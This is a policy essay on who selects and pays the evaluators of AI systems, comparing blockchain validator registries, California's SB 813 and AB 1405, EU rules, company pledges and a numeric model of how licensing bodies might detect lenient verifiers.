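QuickNode's explorer gives more weight to validators that respond quickly, answer most of their requests and publish their methods. None of these criteria measures how strictly a validator grades. QuickNode also describes a loop in which a validator with more weight attracts more requests, and the resulting history gives it still more weight. Since owners and operators send the requests, a validator they like for grading generously could gain influence over everyone's scores.

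The standard allows a better arrangement because, as De Rossi and colleagues explain, the named validator can be a committee that a program manages. An organiser could set up a program that draws judges at random from a public pool, and operators would name that program instead of a judge. The standard doesn't require this, so customers would have to insist on it. One contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion forum describes how they might do so by placing the payment with a program that releases it only when a group of voters, or a third party both sides trust, confirms the work. Because the buyer has to agree to the conditions beforehand, the agent's operator no longer chooses the grader alone.

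The rules for validators may still change. Participants in the *ERC-8004* forum say revisions are in progress, and they have drafted an extension that coordinates several validators. The extension would help little if the operator could still choose all the validators.

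## What laws, standards and company pledges say about who picks the evaluator

Most rules on AI evaluators, like the ERC-8004 registers, let the operator choose its grader and focus on who may accept the job. They differ considerably on pay, conflicts of interest and publication. The main exceptions to letting operators choose are a clause in European law about systems for police and border authorities, and a Californian recommendation that the state has not yet acted on.

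### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes as a two-tier system. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law to join a public register. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks.

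SB 813 became law as chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which records the governor's approval. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) agrees, as does the bill author's announcement, Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. These sources contradict the AI Frontiers essay that proposes mandatory insurance, which says the bill failed.

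The essay describes an older version of the bill. That version would have protected developers from civil claims if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified their model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have set up a new state commission to write standards. The text that the Senate approved by 37 votes to none on 30 August contained neither the immunity nor the commission, and the bill became law without them.

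In November, the state published recommendations for a much stricter system. The table compares them with the two laws.

| Question | SB 813 (IVOs) | AB 1405 (registered auditors) | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator? | The state designates IVOs, but doesn't assign them; no company has to hire one | The state keeps a register, but doesn't assign auditors | The state licenses IVOs and considers assigning them to companies |
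| Who pays? | The assessed company may pay market rates, but not for a particular result | The audited company may pay reasonable fees | Companies pay fees, with a surcharge for public computing |
| Which conflicts matter? | Dependence on the company, control by it, or financial ties that affect judgement | Ties likely to impair independence, auditing one's own work, and some recent or prospective jobs | Insufficient independence |
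| Who can remove an evaluator? | The agency can suspend or end its designation | The agency can take it off the register; the accountancy board handles accountants | The state can revoke its licence |
| Who receives the findings? | No general duty to publish them; IVOs report yearly on methods and funding | The audited company; no general duty to publish | State regulators receive them unredacted |

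Neither law requires companies to be audited. SB 813 does give them a reason to want an audit, because a court hearing a claim about harm from an AI system may treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A company that expects to be sued would prefer a favourable audit, and the law lets it look for an auditor likely to provide one.

The ban on paying for a particular result would rule out the arrangement in Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, where a rating agency earned its fee only if the issuer liked the rating enough to publish it. An independent verification organization (IVO) could still hope to win a second contract by pleasing the developer. The government agency that writes the detailed criteria may be able to address this, because SB 813 requires it to consider whether an IVO's financial relationships affect its judgement.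 A cap on the income an IVO can earn from one developer would fit that wording.

SB 813 also gives developers some say in the standards, because it requires working groups that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers are unlikely to support a standard that favors one company's strengths, but they may all accept a test that every company can pass.

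In California, SB 813 gives the agency until January 2028 to write its criteria, and AB 1405's registration requirement begins in January 2029. An executive order in September moved some of these deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq.

### Conflicts and complaints under AB 1405

AB 1405 has the more detailed conflict rules. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also can't audit a system it helped to design or run. Anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit while working at the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. For example, an engineer who left a developer's monitoring team eight months ago couldn't audit that monitoring, but a former member of the developer's sales staff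 probably could.

The rule about future jobs is weaker. Auditors may not seek or accept employment with the company while taking part in the audit, but they can apply as soon as they finish. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. The legislature removed that restriction, even though an auditor who hopes to join the company later has a reason to be lenient during the audit.

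Under AB 1405, auditors first apply these rules to themselves. The agency can investigate if somebody reports a violation, but it must give the auditor a chance to correct or contest the violation before removing the auditor from the register. A conflicted auditor may therefore have delivered its report before anyone objects. By contrast, in the exclusion procedure described earlier, someone other than the operator rules on every judge's ties before the work begins.

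Outsiders may also find it hard to notice a problem, because the auditor doesn't have to give its report to anyone except the company it audited. The report must describe any gaps in the evidence and access the auditor received, which would be useful to customers, but the company can keep it private. Complaints are therefore most likely to come from the auditor's own employees. AB 1405 forbids auditors from preventing or punishing these complaints when an employee has reasonable cause to make them.

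Licensed accounting firms can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates them if the agency finds a violation. Two auditors with the same tie to a developer could therefore answer to different bodies.

The law covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so many AI evaluations will fall outside it. It would probably cover an audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish, but probably not a panel that scores a coding agent for customers' benefit.

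### California's proposal to assign evaluators

The November recommendations go further than either law. They call for the state to set baseline standards and require independent verification during training, development and deployment. The Government Operations Agency wrote them with advice from four experts, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One was Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who developed much of the theory behind IVOs.

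CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports a proposal that the state "consider" having officials assign evaluations, so that companies no longer hire their own auditors. This is the clearest official proposal in the United States to take the choice away from frontier developers, though it is only a suggestion to consider the idea.

At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous, who works at METR, said that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had given a similar account but didn't name the evaluators who had spoken to her. Saurous's testimony is better evidence because he was speaking publicly about his own field, although he didn't say that anyone had changed a finding.

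If officials assigned evaluators, companies could not choose their own. But if the officials used their own discretion, companies could lobby them, and evaluators would have a reason to please the officials. A lottery among licensed evaluators would avoid both problems.

Companies would still pay for the evaluations, plus a surcharge to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Payment by the company is less worrying if the state assigns the evaluator and sets the fee, because the company can't switch evaluators after a strict report. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that evaluators would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings. Regulators could then compare evaluators, which neither of the September laws makes easy.

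None of this was law in early December. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, expects quick progress because the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, and most legislators favour stronger rules. But in his statement in CalMatters, Becerra promises incident reporting and the power to shut systems down, and doesn't mention who appoints evaluators. A bill could easily include the emergency powers without changing who hires auditors.

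### Connecticut and the FRONTIER Act

Connecticut has already enacted a pilot for independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to an AI Frontiers essay, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and their certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. Developers would probably select and pay the IVO, according to the essay, as they would under the other proposals it discusses.

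Five approved IVOs would still leave plenty of room to shop for a lenient one, as the earlier example of a five-name shortlist showed. Approval would help if the department rejected lenient applicants, but it would have no track record by which to judge a new IVO.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. This would be stronger than California's approach in one respect, because developers there can avoid evaluation by not hiring an IVO. Under the bill, a developer could still choose a lenient IVO over a strict one. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, had called for a committee vote on the bill.

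These bills and laws are part of a wider push for independent assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of policymakers, companies and campaigners calling for it, and the Finnish foreign ministry says nearly 30 countries support an international statement in favour of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they selected, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

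### European law and certification standards

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a provider that needs a certificate for a high-risk AI system may choose any notified body, an organisation authorised to certify such systems. But Article 31 requires that body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and others with an economic interest in the system.

Under the EU AI Act, providers whose systems need outside assessment can usually choose the notified body that does it. For certain systems intended for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when outside assessment is required, so the provider can't choose a lenient one. For most other uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems without an outside grader.

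The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to appoint qualified, independent external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. The second exception is sensible in such a small field, but the developer runs the search and may find nobody if it asks for a rare combination of skills at short notice. NPR describes outside evaluation of large developers in Europe as recommended but not required.

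ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, covers the firms that certify AI management systems, which are a company's policies and procedures for managing its AI. These firms must protect their impartiality, and national accreditation bodies can check that they do. But the company that wants the certificate normally hires the certifier. The certificate also gives little information about how well a particular agent performs, because it concerns the company's procedures.

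### Standards written by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and lists questions about those conditions and any conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. It can't force a developer to give up control, but it can help show readers how much control the developer had.

One disclosure involves SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, but SecureBio received four and narrowed its work to fit, NPR reports. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A reader who knew only that an independent nonprofit had tested Astra would not know how little time it had.

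Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Such short notice is another reason for an appointing body to clear its pool of judges before any agent arrives.

METR has disclosed conflicts that an ordinary rule about payment would miss. It acknowledged that working with unreleased models and using AI companies' products for free give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. It also shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some people on one project had close personal relationships with such employees. METR now has a policy that weighs potential bias against the skills a project needs. This is reasonable, but METR makes the decision itself, and AB 1405 would likewise leave the decision to the auditor unless somebody complained.

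As well as the access described earlier, the evaluators' open letter of September calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The signatories include the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The letter asks the companies to choose better evaluators, but it does not ask them to let someone else choose.

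Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that he doubts evaluators can secure good contracts alone, because the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator that refuses a bad contract may lose the work to one that accepts it, so a shared standard helps only if enough evaluators refuse contracts that don't meet it.

### The White House accord and the companies' pledges

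In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. They promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary. After a further meeting in December, the White House said the companies had committed to hiring an external auditor by the end of that month and to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes the White House statement directly.)

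The companies hire their own auditors, so each can pick one it already knows. OpenAI says its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. Those four are respected evaluators, but a company less interested in scrutiny could presumably make the same claim about a consultant it picked for being agreeable.

The pledges to embed outside evaluators have produced more detailed terms than the accord, as in Anthropic's agreement with METR, described earlier. OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs. METR will conduct two assessments there, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well). Apollo will see selected models, some unreleased, along with training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's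 systems flagged.

These terms give outsiders a much better view of frontier models than a few days of ordinary access would. Giving OpenAI's assessors specific jobs also makes it harder for the company to satisfy everyone with a single weak test. But the company defines the programme, and an evaluator has to negotiate to examine anything outside its assignment.

The accord also doesn't guarantee the embedded evaluators future work. If Anthropic replaced METR next year with a firm that asked fewer questions, it could still say it had an external evaluator. Public criticism might discourage that change because METR is well known, but a company could replace a smaller evaluator without attracting much attention.

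### The case for letting developers choose

The leading argument for developer choice comes from Hadfield's idea of regulatory markets, which she and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out in 2023. The government would set the safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business and could lose their licences for lax work. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary version, which companies would join to earn public trust and clearer legal protection. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations, including from AI companies.

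Supporters think that government agencies don't understand frontier models well enough to write detailed tests, and that any test they wrote would soon be out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology. If they compete, a developer can leave one that uses obsolete methods or takes three months to do two weeks' work. A lottery would keep sending work to that verifier until the appointing body noticed the problem.

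A market could also increase the supply of qualified evaluators. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, observe that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. They expect the FRONTIER Act to create a separate profession of engineers, security researchers and auditors, whose findings insurers could eventually use to price AI risks. This is a strong argument, because the small size of the field is one of the main obstacles to every method of appointing a panel. But compulsory evaluation would create demand for evaluators even if a public body assigned the work.

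Freedman and Hadfield compare AI with aircraft, medicines and company accounts, where the maker doesn't have the final say on its own product. The comparison supports outside evaluation, but the three industries differ on who picks the evaluator. A drug company can't choose a more lenient government regulator to approve its medicine, whereas a listed company hires its own auditor. An independent verification organization (IVO) chosen by a developer would be in much the same position as that auditor. Their article doesn't discuss who should choose the IVO.

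Scholl objects that verifiers would compete for the approval of the companies they verify. Companies would want a quick, cheap certificate that meets the minimum standard, and a verifier that offered more would lose business. He also doubts that customers would demand stricter verification. People who buy a building want strict fire inspections because they could be inside during a fire, but people who buy an AI system may prefer one with fewer restrictions, since much of the harm it could cause would fall on other people.

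Earlier experience suggests that licensing evaluators doesn't by itself stop them from favouring the companies that choose them. Credit rating agencies had government recognition before the 2008 crash, and Gujarat's regulator had certified the audit teams whose pollution readings proved unreliable. Those auditors were cheaper and less specialised than frontier AI evaluators, who may care more about their professional reputations. But the regulator's power to remove the auditors was evidently not enough to make their readings reliable.

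Scholl accepts that random assignment would stop companies shopping for an easy verifier, but says it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve testing. That seems too strong, because an appointing body could give more work to verifiers whose findings held up when re-checked, or let them compete with proposals for better tests, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest. Verifiers would then compete to impress the appointing body instead of the developer. The body would have to be able to recognise good work, as would a licensing authority.

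### What a licensing body would have to detect

Letting developers choose their verifier is defensible if a lenient verifier expects to lose more by risking its licence than it gains by pleasing clients. In the earlier formula, a verifier gains from leniency when q < d × s, where q is now the chance that it loses its licence over a lenient grade.

Suppose a verifier has five clients who each bring in 20% of its profit (s), and a strict grade would cut the chance of keeping one of them by 30 percentage points (d). The risk of losing its licence deters leniency only if the chance that a lenient grade leads to revocation (q) is at least 6%. If the state re-examines one evaluation in five, recognises leniency half the time, and revokes the licence in half of those cases, q is only 5%.

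The verifier has more reason to be lenient if a reputation for leniency also attracts new clients. If those clients would add a tenth to its profits, q has to be about 15%. Competition makes such gains more likely, because any developer that dislikes its current verifier might switch. The state could raise q to 15% by re-examining three in five evaluations, if the rates of detection and revocation stayed the same, but this would take a lot of the expertise that private verifiers were supposed to supply.

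Leniency is also hard to prove. Suppose the state has a second verifier regrade some agents, and the difference between the two grades has a standard deviation of 8 points across agents. If the first verifier is 10 points too generous on average, regrading four agents gives the state an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest verifier. If the first verifier is only 3 points too generous, the state must regrade about 44 agents for the same odds. That would take 22 years if the verifier grades ten agents a year and the state has two of them regraded.

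Slightly lenient verifiers could keep operating for a long time, and developers could choose them for their leniency. If the state can reliably detect only a 10-point bias, a verifier that is 6 points too generous can keep its licence and may attract the most business. A lower threshold for revoking licences would catch more of these verifiers, but it would also punish more honest ones that happened to evaluate unusual agents.

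The licensing body can't rely on accident records to identify lax verifiers. Suppose a careful verifier keeps the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and a careless one lets it rise to 2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% with the careful verifier and 82% with the careless one, so a clean record is almost no help in telling which is better. Outcome-based standards, which regulatory markets rely on, work best for harms that happen often enough to measure.

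If competition for clients had made all licensed verifiers lenient, having them regrade each other's work would not reveal it. The licensing body would need to check their grades against something that doesn't depend on winning clients, such as its own expert panel or AI agents in which it had planted known faults.

The state also has to be willing to penalise verifiers. If Connecticut approved five IVOs and then revoked one licence, it would lose a fifth of its verifiers, and that IVO's clients would have to find another. Verifiers may therefore expect officials to hesitate before revoking a licence. The threat of a smaller penalty would be more believable, and SB 813 requires procedures for suspending a designation as well as ending it. Clark and Hadfield would also let private regulators penalise developers, so that a verifier that finds a fault can do something other than drop a paying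 client.

Above all, the licensing body has to see the evaluations. Neither of California's laws regularly gives the agency findings to compare, though the November proposal would. Until California adopts that proposal or a similar one, a lenient auditor has little reason to fear losing its place on the register as long as its clients are happy.
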